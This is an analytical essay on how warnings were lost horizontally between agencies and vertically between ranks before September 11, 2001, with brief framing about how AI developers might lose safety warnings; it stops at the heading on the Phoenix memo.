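# Horizontal and vertical failures of warning: September 11 and AI developers

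## Two ways a warning can be lost

An organisation loses a warning when some of its people know of a danger, or know part of it, and nobody acts on that knowledge before the harm comes. This can happen because different units each know part of the danger and never compare what they know, or because the knowledge does not pass between the people who have it and the people with authority to act. Both kinds of loss preceded the attacks of September 11, 2001, in which al Qaeda, Usama bin Ladin's militant network, hijacked four airliners and killed nearly 3,000 people in the United States. That summer, intelligence agencies sent the president and senior officials a stream of reports that al Qaeda was about to strike. Meanwhile, working-level staff at the CIA and the FBI had specific, checkable leads about particular people or events. According to *The System Was Blinking Red*, a chapter of the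 9/11 Commission's 2004 report, nobody who worked on those leads connected them to the threat reports that were alarming the leadership.

AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, face a related problem. An engineer or tester may see that a system is unsafe before anyone with the power to hold it back. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), a paper on what AI can learn from past disasters, says that safety decisions depend on communication. Whether such a company is more likely to lose a warning between its teams or between its ranks depends on what each kind of loss involves. The terms for describing these losses come mostly from intelligence work.

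### What a stovepipe is

A stovepipe is a channel that carries information up and down one organisation or unit but not across to others. The term comes from the pipe that carries smoke from a stove straight up through the roof, with no opening into the next room. For example, an analyst's report might go to a section chief, then a division head, then the agency's director, without ever reaching an analyst at another agency who is investigating the same man.

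Americans were using the image well before 2001. Merriam-Webster's *stovepiped* dates the adjective, in the sense of isolated in a way that hinders cooperation, to 1988. The earliest citation in Word Spy's *stovepipe organization* is a 1991 business article in which executives blame the structure for poor responsiveness to customers. In government, the House Intelligence Committee's *IC21*, a 1996 staff study, called for the intelligence agencies to move away from their "traditional stovepipe approach to collection", in which signals interception, satellite imagery and spying were managed largely separately. The word could still puzzle people outside the United States, such as the British linguist Geoffrey Sampson, who kept meeting "stovepipe applications" in American business writing and wanted to know what about real stovepipes made the metaphor work. His colleague Murphy (2001), in *stovepipe*,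 passed the question on to a mailing list of dialect scholars.

The word "stovepipe" became famous with a different meaning in 2003, after the United States invaded Iraq and did not find the weapons of mass destruction its government had warned of. Seymour Hersh of *The New Yorker* reported that a policy office in the Pentagon had bypassed the usual vetting and "stovepiped" many of its findings to the highest officials. Merriam-Webster now quotes his sentence to illustrate the verb. An article in the Sun Journal explained the term as sending unconfirmed reports up to decision-makers without analysis. The American Heritage definition, which Wordnik reproduces, likewise describes information moving up a hierarchy without the intermediate levels knowing about it. The problem in the Iraq case was too much vertical flow.

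The two meanings are closely related, and the upward one is older than the Iraq debate. Zimmer (2005), in *to "stovepipe"*, quoted a July 1995 newspaper column in which William Safire described stovepiping as spies' slang for sending compartmentalised data "directly up top", with no vetting by other agencies and no coordination with the police. Other agencies can neither learn what such a channel carries nor correct it. The dictionary entry *stovepipe* covers both problems, defining the word as a conduit that crosses vertical levels efficiently but does not disperse widely. President George W. Bush, whose officials Hersh was writing about, used the word for the lack of sharing, and Merriam-Webster quotes his remark that the FBI and the CIA had been "kind of stovepiped". Bush's usage is the relevant one when a true warning fails to get through, whereas Hersh's story is about bad information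 that did.

Stovepipes often exist for good reasons. Each American department commands its own people and answers for what they do, so each wants its own intelligence apparatus. *How to Do It?*, the 9/11 Commission's chapter on reorganising the government, says it is hard to break the pipes down when there are "so many stoves that are legally and politically entitled" to have them. Agencies also have reason to restrict who sees their reports. The Commission's *Counterterrorism Evolves* cites the case of Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who sold the Soviet Union the names of American agents, a number of whom died as a result.

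### Horizontal failure and vertical failure

In a horizontal failure, people miss a warning because units outside each other's chain of command do not share or combine their information. For example, a railway company's bridge inspectors might notice cracks in a viaduct that are harmless under present loads, while freight planners in another division prepare to run heavier trains over it. Neither group has found anything alarming, so nobody sees the danger until someone combines the two facts.

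Information can fail to cross the boundary in several ways. The 9/11 Commission described data that another agency could have had if it had asked, reports that went out only through a restricted channel, and requests that failed because the rules forbade sharing. Behind all of these it saw the "need to know" principle, which assumes that somebody can tell in advance who will need a piece of information. The bridge inspectors could not have told. Incentives made the problem worse, because officials risked criminal, civil or internal penalties for sharing too much but faced none for sharing too little.

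In a vertical failure, the warning goes missing between the people who hold it and the people with authority to act. This can happen on the way up, at the top, or on the way down.

In upward loss, someone stops, delays or softens the warning before it reaches a decision-maker. The railway's inspector writes that the viaduct may collapse this winter, the regional manager reduces this to a recommendation for closer monitoring, and the director's summary lists the structure as "fair". In non-response, the warning reaches a decision-maker who does not act on it. The director reads the inspector's own words but keeps the line open because the freight contract is worth too much. In downward loss, leaders are alarmed, but no usable instruction or information reaches the people who could act. The director tells every region to take special care with bridges, but the signallers never hear which bridge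 is at risk or that they should slow the trains.

On a strict reading, non-response is not a stovepipe. A stovepipe is a channel, and the channel has worked once the director has read the inspector's sentence. Whatever went wrong afterwards was a matter of judgement or priorities. The distinction matters in practice because the usual remedies for stovepipes (shared databases, joint centres, longer distribution lists) don't help when someone has read the warning and is not moved by it. The MacArthur Foundation's *Why Intelligence Sharing Can't Always Make Us Safer*, a commentary from the Obama years, makes a related argument. It says critics were blaming an intelligence failure on poor sharing, when the harder problem was getting usable information to the decision-maker in time to make a difference. It adds that sharing takes time, and that details are lost or garbled as a report passes from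 hand to hand.

Non-response belongs among the vertical failures, even though the strict reading is right about the word. One reason is that a report can reach the right person in a form that gives them nothing to decide. Another is that ignoring warnings can stop later ones from arriving. *The Ethical Knowledge Gap* (2026), a paper on software organisations, argues that these organisations are often aware of a problem because staff have raised it, but those with authority do not give the staff's judgement enough credit to act on it. The paper connects this with research by Morrison and Milliken, who showed in 2000 how employees come to withhold bad news when they expect speaking up to be useless, risky or unwelcome. If that is correct, non-response in one year produces upward loss in the next, and an investigator who counted only undelivered messages would miss the cause of the silence.

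### Four questions to ask of any lost warning

Who held the warning? Who needed it? Did one chain of command join them? And what could the recipient have done with it?

A failure of warning between two people is vertical if one is the other's superior, directly or through intermediate ranks, and horizontal if neither is. A common boss far above both does not make the failure vertical, because then no government with a president could have a horizontal failure. Two branch offices of one agency can therefore fail each other horizontally, since neither commands the other. The form of a vertical failure depends on how far the warning got and in which direction it was going.

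Asking what the recipient could have done with a warning guards against hindsight. A warning that would have changed nothing if received was no great loss, whatever route it failed to take. A border officer can do almost nothing with a general statement that an attack is coming, but a president can respond by ordering every agency to go back through its files. A specific lead, such as a name and a visa record, is of little use to a president but very useful to an officer at passport control.

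The questions apply to one holder and one person in need at a time. Most warnings involve several such pairs, so the same warning can be lost in both directions. If the regional manager waters down the inspector's report and the freight planners never receive it, the warning about the cracks has been lost both upward and horizontally. Something similar happened with Zacarias Moussaoui, a flight student whom immigration officers arrested in Minnesota in August 2001. The 9/11 Commission found no evidence that anyone briefed the FBI's acting director on him. The CIA's director was briefed but considered it an FBI case and did not raise it with anyone at the FBI or the White House.

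The two directions can also share a cause. The 9/11 Commission thought "information sharing" was too narrow a label for what went wrong, because it described the symptoms. In each of the Commission's examples, nobody was firmly in charge of the case and able to draw intelligence from anywhere in the government, assign tasks, and take obstacles to someone senior enough to resolve them. This suggests that horizontal failures are not purely a matter of units failing to talk to each other. Two units that do not share information usually have a superior who could make them share it but has not heard about the problem.

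In an AI developer, the ranks run from researchers, engineers and contractors up through managers to the executives and the board. The units are the teams that train models, test them and secure the company's computers. Across the industry, the rival companies are also units. Each holds detailed logs of its own systems' failures, and according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), these logs are not shared with the rest of the industry.

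### The American bodies and briefs of 2001

The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) gathers and analyses foreign intelligence. The 1947 law that established it denied it police, subpoena and law-enforcement powers and any role in internal security, partly because the FBI lobbied for the internal security work and partly, as the 9/11 Commission recounts, because people feared an American Gestapo. George Tenet headed the CIA in 2001. As Director of Central Intelligence, he also nominally led all the other intelligence agencies, but he controlled neither their budgets nor the hiring and firing of most of their senior managers.

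The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI), part of the Justice Department, investigates crime and terrorism within the United States. It did most of its work in 56 field offices, which were quite separate from one another and largely free to set their own priorities. The bureau judged performance by arrests, indictments and convictions, which made slow intelligence work a poor career choice. It also put one office in charge of each investigation. The New York office had the bin Ladin case, so most of what the FBI knew about al Qaeda was there, and other offices had little reason to work on a case that would bring them no credit. The 9/11 Commission wrote that the bureau "lacked the ability to know what it knew". The Los Angeles Times' *Counter-Terrorism Was a ‘Backwater’* reports commission staff findings that field agents usually did not know what colleagues in their own office were investigating,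 let alone those in another city.

An FBI agent answered to a field office, then to headquarters, the attorney general and the president. A CIA analyst answered, through Tenet, to the president. The president was therefore the lowest-ranking person with authority over both.

The National Security Council (NSC) was supposed to help with that. In 2001 its statutory members were the president, the vice president and the secretaries of state and defense, but a White House staff under the national security advisor, Condoleezza Rice, did much of its work. One of its committees, the Counterterrorism Security Group (CSG), brought together officials from the agencies concerned with terrorism. Rice called it the "nerve center" for running that summer's crisis. Its chairman, the veteran civil servant Richard Clarke, could coordinate the agencies' work but had no power to give them orders. The 1998 directive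 that defined his job let him advise on budgets and coordinate the drafting of guidelines that the agencies would then agree on. Clarke and his staff saw a great deal of terrorism reporting, but not the internal material that the CIA, the FBI and the National Security Agency, which intercepts communications, did not share.

Senior officials received intelligence in two daily documents. The CIA prepared the President's Daily Brief (PDB) for the president and a handful of other officials. It contained six to eight fairly short articles on subjects that CIA staff chose. The Senior Executive Intelligence Brief (SEIB) went to a wider group and generally covered the same subjects, usually with less information to protect sources and methods. Like their predecessors, the attorney general, the FBI director and Clarke received the SEIB but not the PDB. The two officials who ran federal law enforcement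 inside the United States therefore usually got less information in their daily brief than the president did.

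## The warnings that reached the president in the summer of 2001

### From March to August

In the spring of 2001, American officials were receiving more reports of planned terrorist attacks than at any time since the alert over the millennium plots of late 1999. At the end of March, the intelligence agencies circulated an advisory about a heightened threat from Sunni extremists to American facilities and personnel. For the next few weeks, the CIA worried mainly about Abu Zubaydah, a major figure in the millennium plots. One source said he was planning an attack in a country that its analysts thought might be Israel, or perhaps Saudi Arabia or India. According to the 9/11 Commission, Clarke passed these warnings on to Rice. He had also warned her on March 23 that terrorists might set off a truck bomb on Pennsylvania Avenue, which would destroy the West Wing, and that he thought al Qaeda had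 cells in the United States.

A few reports that spring concerned attacks on American soil. In mid-May an anonymous caller told the US embassy in the United Arab Emirates that bin Ladin supporters were in the United States planning an attack with explosives. The Counterterrorism Security Group put "UBL: Operation Planned in U.S." at the top of its agenda for May 17 (UBL was the official shorthand for bin Ladin), but nobody could corroborate the call. On May 29 Clarke suggested that Rice ask Tenet what more the government could do to stop Abu Zubaydah. When the attacks come, he wrote, "we will wonder what more we could have done to stop them".

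The reports became more urgent in June. On June 25 Clarke told Rice and her deputy, Stephen Hadley, that six intelligence reports described al Qaeda personnel warning of an attack. Three days later he wrote to Rice that the signs of attack planning "had reached a crescendo". He and analysts at the State Department and three intelligence agencies thought a major attack, or a series of them, was likely in July. According to one report, something "very, very, very, very" big was about to happen. On June 30 top officials received a briefing under the headline "Bin Ladin Planning High-Profile Attacks". Tenet later told the Commission that in his world "the system was blinking red", and that by late July it could not "get any worse".

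Some officials suspected deception. Hadley told Tenet in July that Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy secretary of defense, was questioning the reporting because bin Ladin might only be studying how the Americans reacted. The question was reasonable, since bin Ladin had just released a new recruitment tape and his lieutenants were promising "important surprises" on Arabic television. Tenet replied that he had answered the Defense Department's questions and that the reporting was convincing. Clarke had already argued in June that the pattern was too sophisticated to be a psychological operation, and the CIA agreed.

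A senior official in the CIA's Counterterrorist Center told the Commission that he and a colleague were considering resigning that summer to go public with their concerns. The Commission tells the story only to show how anxious he was. It seems more likely that he doubted the government was doing enough about the warning than that he thought it was failing to get up the CIA's chain of command, because his own director was just as alarmed and saw the president every day.

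The alarm faded from mid-July, when reports indicated that bin Ladin had delayed his plans, perhaps by two months, but not abandoned them. On July 27 Clarke told Rice and Hadley that the spike in intelligence about an imminent attack had stopped, and he urged them to keep readiness high through the August holidays. *9-11*, by a former staff member of Congress's Joint Inquiry into the attacks, describes the same rise and fall in the daily intelligence briefings of the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. These briefings normally included one unchanging slide on terrorism a week. At the peak the slide changed constantly and appeared more often, and in August it went back to normal. The most famous warning of the summer therefore reached the president after the alarm had begun to fade.

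### The item of August 6

Bush had asked his CIA briefers several times whether any of the threats pointed to the United States. On August 6, at his ranch in Crawford, Texas, he received a President's Daily Brief item titled "Bin Ladin Determined to Strike in US". It was the 36th item that year on bin Ladin or al Qaeda, and the first about a possible attack inside the United States.

Accounts of who prompted the article briefly differed. The National Security Archive's *Excerpts from April 8, 2004 Testimony of Dr. Condoleezza Rice* show commissioner Richard Ben-Veniste noting that the CIA first told the Commission in writing that one of its employees had initiated the article, then said that the president's questions had led to it. The Commission's final account allows for both. The CIA decided to write the article after reflecting on Bush's questions, so he was expecting an answer, but two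 of the analysts involved also saw a chance to warn him that they considered the threat of an attack in the United States "both current and serious".

The White House declassified the item in April 2004, and War on the Rocks' *'Bin Ladin Determined To Strike'* (2021) reproduces the text. These were its points, in order:

| What the item told the president | Period it concerned |
|---|---|
| Bin Ladin had wanted to attack inside the United States since 1997 and had hinted at this in American television interviews | 1997–98 |
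| After American missiles hit his base in Afghanistan, he told followers he wanted to retaliate in Washington | 1998 |
| He planned to use an Egyptian militant's access to the United States to mount a strike | 1998 |
| Ahmed Ressam, whose plan to attack Los Angeles airport had failed, said that Abu Zubaydah had encouraged him and that bin Ladin knew of it | 1998–99 |
| The bombings of two American embassies in Africa showed that bin Ladin prepares attacks years in advance and that setbacks do not deter him | 1993–98 |
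| Al Qaeda members, some of them US citizens, had lived in or visited the country for years, and the group apparently had a support structure there | Continuing, with examples from the 1990s |
| A bin Ladin cell in New York was recruiting young Muslim Americans for attacks | 1998 |
| Bin Ladin wanted to hijack an American aircraft to free prisoners (the CIA could not corroborate this) | 1998 |
| The FBI had noticed suspicious activity that fitted "preparations for hijackings or other types of attacks", and somebody had recently been watching federal buildings in New York | 1998–2001 |
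| The FBI was conducting about 70 full field investigations that it considered related to bin Ladin | 2001 |
| The CIA and FBI were investigating the May call to the embassy in the Emirates | 2001 |

### History or warning

Bush told the Commission that the item was "historical in nature". *Commission Meeting with the President and Vice President of the United States* (Zelikow, 2004) contains the notes that the Commission's executive director took of that interview, which are not verbatim. In them, Bush says that he already knew al Qaeda was dangerous, that the item contained nothing about a specific attack, and that Tenet had told him the threat was overseas. He also says that if his advisers had told him about a cell in the United States, he would have ordered them to destroy it.

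Much of the text supports Bush. Seven of the eleven points concern 1999 or earlier, no point gives a date or target for a coming attack, and the item recommends no action. His remark about cells is harder to reconcile with the text, because the item's last sentence describes an unconfirmed report of such a group planning attacks with explosives. Rice went further than Bush when she testified that "there was no new threat information" in the item. But *The August 6, 2001 PDB* (2004), a fact sheet the White House issued two days after her testimony, lists two recent incidents, the New York surveillance and the embassy call.

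The text also supports the analysts' reading. The title is about what bin Ladin was determined to do now, and the last two paragraphs are about current activity. The point about the African embassies also affects how to read the text around it. If bin Ladin spends years preparing an attack and setbacks don't deter him, a threat he made in 1998 is still a threat in 2001. But the analysts never wrote that the danger was current and serious. They left the president to work out what they wanted him to understand. They also ended on the investigations already under way, so a busy reader could easily conclude that the matter was in hand.

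President Bush recalled finding it "heartening" that 70 FBI investigations were under way, and Rice cited them in her testimony to explain why she had seen nothing further to do about al Qaeda cells. The notes to the 9/11 Commission's report show that the figure was a poor reason for comfort. It counted each person connected to an investigation separately, and it included fund-raising cases, one dead person, four people who had long been in custody and eight investigations that the FBI had already closed. The CIA analyst who wrote the briefing item had sent a draft to an FBI colleague to check, but someone added the 70 investigations afterwards, and the FBI analyst never saw the final version.

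The alarming details were also shaky. The only report from that period that mentioned hijacking came from a man who walked into an FBI office, and officials judged that he had made it up. The surveillance in New York turned out to be two men photographing buildings, and one of the men had an immigration appointment there. The White House described their behaviour as consistent with tourism. That description was somewhat too simple, since the co-worker who had asked for the pictures had forged papers and fled when the FBI started asking about him, but after two years the bureau could not connect any of them to terrorism. A more vigorous response to the item might therefore have begun with false leads, but it would still have made senior people ask what the FBI knew about al Qaeda in the United States.

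Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a warning. Rice told the commissioners that a warning suggests an attack is impending, and that the August 6 item contained nothing specific enough. Commissioner Timothy Roemer replied that a report with a place, time and date is actionable intelligence. He thought a report that the United States might be attacked should be enough to bring the most senior officials together. Roemer's standard is more sensible for a president, who can order people to find the missing details. Under Rice's standard, a leader would have no reason to act until someone else had already found most of those details.

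### What happened to the item

The 9/11 Commission found that the item did not prompt the Counterterrorism Security Group or any other NSC body to meet about a possible strike in the United States. It also found no sign that Bush and his top advisers discussed the possibility again before September 11. Bush could not recall raising the item with the attorney general, John Ashcroft, and did not know whether Rice had.

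Ashcroft saw only the SEIB, which on August 7 carried an article under the same title. That article left out the hijackings, the buildings in New York, the call to the embassy and the 70 investigations. At the 9/11 Commission's hearing *Law Enforcement and the Intelligence Community* (2004), Ben-Veniste asked who had made the cuts. John McLaughlin, Tenet's deputy, said that the CIA's analysis directorate made such decisions, and that the SEIB was new and its rules were still taking shape. Editors left out information that lacked written documentation, and the CIA analyst had got some of the FBI material by telephone. They also left out ongoing operations, such as the search for the caller.

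Officials defended the cuts in comments to the Associated Press. In *Officials*, Solomon (2004) quotes one as saying that nobody used the SEIB to pass on actionable intelligence, and reports that the CIA, FBI, customs, immigration and White House counterterrorism officials had received the May report about explosives directly. The defence is fair, but it covers only specialists who already had the raw report. Bob Graham, a former chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, was worried about everyone else. He accepted that they might not know everything the president knew, but thought they should at least know that something was missing.

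According to *9-11*, the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) refused on two consecutive evenings to endorse the SEIB article before publication. Its supervisors later told the Joint Inquiry's staff that the article was merely a historical summary and that its title did not match its content. The article was nearly the same as the text Bush had received, but it lacked the current FBI material. The supervisors' reaction suggests that this material was what justified the title, though it evidently wasn't enough to change Bush's impression.

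### Instructions that did not reach the field

The same thing had gone wrong a month earlier, at the height of the alarm. On July 5 Clarke met representatives of the agencies that guarded American borders, airports and buildings: the Immigration and Naturalization Service (INS), the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the Coast Guard, the Secret Service, the Customs Service, the FBI and the CIA. The CIA briefed the group, mostly about threats overseas, but nobody asked the agencies how they planned to respond or told them what to do.

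Those who attended recalled being told not to disseminate what they had heard, which they took to mean that they could brief their superiors but not send advisories to the field. The INS representative asked for a summary to share with field offices but never received one. The Customs representative worked around the restriction by sending an advisory that used only historical facts, such as the Ressam case, to suggest a threat. One NSC official remembered a looser instruction, to "do what you can" with the information within the classification rules, but even if he was right, inspectors at passport control still had no information they could act on.

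Clarke thought the agencies had been sufficiently alerted. Four days after the attacks, he wrote to Rice that they had known his group expected a major attack, possibly in the United States. This may well be true, but it doesn't show that they knew what to do. Roger Cressey, who worked on counterterrorism at the NSC, told the Commission that the group never told agencies how to respond. He said that agencies operating overseas had a "playbook" for such threats but domestic agencies did not. The NSC staff had done much the same in June 2000, when the threat was lower. After a meeting on border and port security, one staff member reported telling the agencies that there was no information about attacks in the United States but that their officers should remain vigilant.

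The FBI's messages also did little to help prevent an attack. On July 2 its counterterrorism division told federal, state and local agencies that it had no information indicating a credible threat of attack in the United States, although it could not rule one out. It asked them for "extreme vigilance" but suggested no specific steps. On July 19 the acting director, Thomas Pickard, told the heads of the field offices to have their evidence response teams ready to move if an attack happened, but he did not ask the offices to look for plots.

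Rice believed the FBI had told all its field offices to watch suspected terrorists more closely and contact informants, and an NSC document from the time also describes such an order. But the only record the FBI could find was an April 13 message that asked for information about Sunni extremism and did not mention a threat inside the United States. The Commission's staff spoke to agents around the country and found little sign that the concern had spread beyond the New York office. The head of the Miami office said he learned how high the threat had been only after September 11.

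Pickard said that after two briefings that summer his superior, Ashcroft, told him he did not want to hear about the threats any more. Ashcroft denied it. Pickard dated the remark to July 12. According to the Justice Department, the only other people in the room were Ashcroft's deputy and his chief of staff, and both said Ashcroft had made no such statement. But Dale Watson, the FBI's counterterrorism chief, recalled Pickard complaining after one of the briefings that Ashcroft did not want to hear about the threats because "nothing ever happened". Watson's account makes it less likely that Pickard invented the story after the attacks, but Watson had heard it only from Pickard. There are no records of what was said, and Pickard and Ashcroft did not get on. The Commission could not resolve the dispute.

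Ashcroft told the Commission that he had asked Pickard about attacks in the United States and that Pickard had said there was no intelligence about any. Pickard remembered saying that the reports concerned overseas targets but that he could not assure Ashcroft there would be no attacks in the United States. Either way, Ashcroft assumed that the FBI was doing what it needed to do, and he later acknowledged that this was a dangerous assumption. He did not ask what the FBI was doing, and he did not tell it or the INS, which was also part of his department, to take any specific action.

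### The case for the defence

The main argument in the government's defence is that the reports gave no time, place, method or target, and mostly pointed overseas. The official investigations largely support this. The congressional Joint Inquiry's *Abridged Findings and Conclusions* states that none of the intelligence identified the time, place and specific nature of the September 11 attacks. The 9/11 Commission agreed that the threat reports contained few specifics, and could not say for certain that they related to the plot. Rice also pointed out that nobody could have fitted stronger cockpit doors to the nation's airliners during a three-month spike in threats; that work needed to start years before.

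The president was also briefed on many subjects besides bin Ladin. The former staff member estimates in *9-11* that Bush saw about 1,400 PDB articles between January 20 and September 10, of which about 40, or one in 35, related to bin Ladin. China, which had forced down an American reconnaissance plane in April, was a bigger topic in the SEIBs that spring and summer. The one-in-35 figure is an eight-month average, however, and understates how much attention the threat got at its peak, when Tenet was also discussing it with Bush in person.

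Vagueness alone does not explain the limited response to the warnings at home, because the government did much more abroad with information that was often vague too. Central Command raised the alert for troops in six countries to the highest level, and the Fifth Fleet left its port in Bahrain. Tenet asked about 20 foreign intelligence services to detain al Qaeda members and harass their cells. Vice President Cheney called the Saudi crown prince. The government quickly closed the embassy in Yemen after a more specific threat. At home, the FAA told airlines to "exercise prudence", and none of the few security directives it issued that summer tightened passenger checkpoints.

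The reports also did not point overseas quite as clearly as the defence suggests. Some mentioned only unspecified "U.S. interests". The 9/11 Commission found that when a report did not specify a location, officials presumed the attack would be abroad. The Joint Inquiry describes a modest but relatively steady stream of reports since 1998 about possible attacks inside the United States, though the agencies generally thought the attacks would most likely come elsewhere. Most of the reports about domestic attacks came from human informants, whom officials trusted less than the intercepted communications behind most of the reports about attacks abroad.

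The defence therefore explains why nobody protected the World Trade Center or grounded particular flights, but not why nobody asked the FBI to show what it was doing about al Qaeda in the United States. Asking would have taken very little effort, and nobody needed to know the date or target of an attack to do it.

### Later accounts of other briefings

*State of Denial*, a 2006 book by the journalist Bob Woodward, describes a meeting on July 10, 2001 between Rice, Tenet and Cofer Black, the head of the CIA's Counterterrorist Center. The New York Sun's *Records Confirm Rice Was Warned Prior to 9/11* quotes the book as saying that the CIA officials remembered the meeting as the "starkest warning" they had given the White House about al Qaeda. According to Woodward, they felt they were not getting through to Rice.

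Rice was at first not sure that the meeting had taken place, and said she would have remembered such a forceful warning. Her spokesman then confirmed the meeting but described the information as a summary of the previous weeks' reporting. The White House's *The Rest of the Story* (2006) adds that she had asked for the same material to be sent to Ashcroft and to Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld. According to HeraldNet's *Rice disputes report of terror warning*, Tenet had told the 9/11 Commission in January 2004 that he believed Rice took the warning seriously, which is the evidence hardest to reconcile with Woodward's version. The spokesman said the Commission had known about the briefing (UPI, 2006), yet the Commission's final report did not mention it.

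Kurt Eichenwald, another journalist, argued on CNN in 2012 that the August 6 item belonged to a consistent series of briefings to the president and should have led to a higher level of alert. Bush's former press secretary, Ari Fleischer, gave the usual reply that the item was not specific and that most of the reporting pointed overseas. The notes of Bush's interview became public in November 2022. The Intercept (2022), though scathing about Bush, found no groundbreaking revelations in them. All of this makes it harder to argue that the White House had too few warnings, but it is much weaker evidence that anyone there received details that would have identified the plot.

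### Where the warnings stopped

General warnings travelled upward well. Tenet had them, Bush needed them, and the two men shared a chain of command and met daily. The clearest exception was the warning about al Qaeda cells in the United States. Clarke told Rice that he thought there were some. She could not remember whether she had discussed this with Bush, who said that nobody had ever mentioned cells to him. If both memories are accurate, that part of the warning got only as far as Rice, one rank below the president.

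The August 6 item reached Bush, so the failure that followed was non-response. The way the item was written contributed to it, since its conclusion was hard to find and it ended with a reassuring number. The field offices and border inspectors suffered downward loss, because their superiors, up to the attorney general, knew of the danger and sent them nothing they could use. The cuts to the SEIB were strictly a horizontal failure, since the CIA had no authority over Ashcroft. They did damage because the president, who did have that authority, never made up for them by talking to Ashcroft.

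The failure at the July 5 meeting is the hardest to classify. It is better described as downward loss, although it looks horizontal because Clarke could not give orders to anyone in the room. Hadley told the Commission that he and Rice did not think it was their job to coordinate the domestic agencies, and that they relied on Clarke's group to connect foreign and domestic threats. The White House was therefore sending its alarm down through an official who could not turn it into instructions.

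The warnings did not identify an attacker or a date, so the INS and the FBI could not have hunted for a particular person. If ordered to, however, they could have searched their own files for people with links to al Qaeda who were already in the country. By late August, working-level staff at the FBI and the CIA were handling leads about such people.

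## The leads that stayed inside the CIA and the FBI

### Two men with American visas

By the summer of 2001, the CIA had known for a year and a half about two of the future hijackers, Khalid al Mihdhar and Nawaf al Hazmi. In late 1999, analysts at the National Security Agency (NSA) studied communications about men called Khalid, Nawaf and Salem, and officials suspected that "something nefarious might be afoot". In January 2000, the CIA tracked Khalid to a meeting of al Qaeda members in Kuala Lumpur and learned his full name and that he had a US visa. It did not tell the FBI about the visa or put him on the State Department's watchlist of suspected terrorists, which might have stopped him at an embassy or an airport.

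Nobody asked the NSA who Nawaf was, and the NSA saw its job as answering requests, not researching identities on its own initiative. According to the 9/11 Commission's *Foresight—and Hindsight* (2004), NSA analysts could quickly have found his surname, Hazmi, in the agency's database. The State Department could then have found that Hazmi had obtained a visa in the same city as Mihdhar, on almost the same day.

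The men flew on to Bangkok, where the CIA lost them. On January 12 and again on the 14th, the head of the CIA's al Qaeda unit told his superiors that officers were still tracking the group, although they had already lost it. On January 15 Mihdhar and Hazmi landed in Los Angeles. A cable reporting Hazmi's flight arrived in March. Several people in the unit opened it, but the officer who had handled the case had moved on to other work, and nobody else followed up.

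In January 2001 a source shared by the CIA and the FBI looked at a photograph from Kuala Lumpur and was 90 percent certain that it showed Khallad, an al Qaeda figure who had helped direct the bombing of the American destroyer *Cole* in Yemen three months before. The identification made Mihdhar look more dangerous, but the CIA did not share it with the FBI agents investigating the bombing. The 9/11 Commission attributed this to a gap in routine rather than ill will. The CIA officer who interviewed the source was a friend of the FBI agent present, but the agent did not understand the source's languages and the officer usually did not translate. The agent later received the reports that the CIA circulated to other agencies, but the identification appeared only in the CIA's internal reports. Tenet and Cofer Black later testified to Congress that the FBI had had access to the identification from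 the beginning. They were wrong, which suggests that the CIA's leaders did not know what their agency had failed to share.

In mid-May a CIA official on loan to the FBI, whom the Commission calls John, was wondering where the expected attacks might occur. He went back to old cables and saw that Mihdhar had a visa and that Hazmi had flown to Los Angeles. John concluded that "something bad was definitely up", but he was thinking about Southeast Asia and did not raise the American connection with his FBI counterparts. His posting did not get the information to the FBI, although placing people from one agency in another is a common remedy for poor information sharing.

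### The meeting in New York and the wall

On June 11, three analysts visited the FBI agents in New York working on the *Cole* case. The Commission calls them Jane, from FBI headquarters; Dave, from the CIA; and Mary, an FBI analyst on loan to the CIA's bin Ladin unit. Jane showed the agents surveillance photographs from Kuala Lumpur and asked if they recognised a particular suspect in the bombing. The agents wanted to know why anyone had been following these people.

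Jane knew only what she had read in NSA reports, which nobody could share with criminal investigators without permission from an office in the Justice Department. She therefore did not mention that the reports linked Mihdhar to a suspected terrorist facility in the Middle East, which the agents would have recognised from their own earlier work. Dave knew about the visa, Hazmi's flight and the identification of Khallad. He volunteered nothing, and later said he was not authorised to answer FBI questions about CIA information. Jane assumed he would have spoken up if he had known the answers. *Spying Blind* (Zegart 2007), a political scientist's study of the two agencies before the attacks, gives a slightly different account, in which an agent pressed for more and the CIA analyst said he might be able to share it in the coming days or weeks. In both versions the agents left without the information.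 Two days later Mihdhar received a new American visa, and on July 4 he flew to New York.

The restriction on Jane's reports was part of "the wall", a set of laws and internal guidelines on sharing information between intelligence investigations, which look for future threats, and criminal investigations, which prepare cases for court. Many FBI staff believed the two had to stay entirely separate. The law was much less strict than that, and the misunderstanding did serious damage in August.

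That summer John asked Mary to go through the Kuala Lumpur material again in her free time. She started on July 24, found the visa cable the same day, and on August 21 found the cable about Hazmi's flight. The next day the immigration service told her and Jane that Mihdhar had entered the country on July 4. The two men went onto the watchlist on August 24, and Jane drafted a request for the FBI's New York office to find Mihdhar. According to Zegart, Jane was worried enough to telephone an agent there before finishing the draft, which she had never done before. But she did not send the request until August 28, and she marked it "Routine", which gave New York 30 days to respond. She later told Justice Department investigators that the case had seemed "no bigger" than other intelligence investigations.

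One of the *Cole* agents read the request and wanted to join the search. Jane told him that the wall kept criminal agents out and that he had to destroy his copy. He asked her to check with the FBI's national security lawyers. She then told him they had said that only intelligence agents could join the search or any interview of Mihdhar if he was found. He replied angrily, "someday someone will die", and Jane answered that she had not made the rules. She appears to have misunderstood them. The FBI wanted Mihdhar because of his possible connection to the *Cole* bombing, so the agent could have looked for him under the existing criminal case, and the NSA had already approved giving him its information. The Commission concluded that everyone involved was confused about the rules.

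The FBI assigned the search to a single agent who had never handled a counterterrorism lead. Zegart attributes this to the bureau's preference for convictions, which left intelligence work to the agents with the least standing. Until that June, the New York bin Ladin squad had kept all but one of its agents on criminal cases. The agent checked local databases and the hotel Mihdhar had named on his entry form. On September 11 he sent a request to Los Angeles. That night another New York agent requested a public records search for Mihdhar and within hours had his correct address in San Diego. Hazmi was listed in the San Diego telephone directory. Both men had also had numerous contacts with an FBI informant in the city, but the *Abridged Findings and Conclusions* of Congress's Joint Inquiry states that the office handling the informant had received none of the intelligence about them.

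Most of these failures were horizontal, either between the CIA and the FBI or between parts of the FBI that did not command each other. But the Commission also found no evidence that anyone above the deputy chief of a section in the FBI's counterterrorism division had a substantive discussion of the search. Someone more senior could have assigned more agents, changed the deadline, or asked the lawyers to reconsider the question.

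### The Phoenix memo

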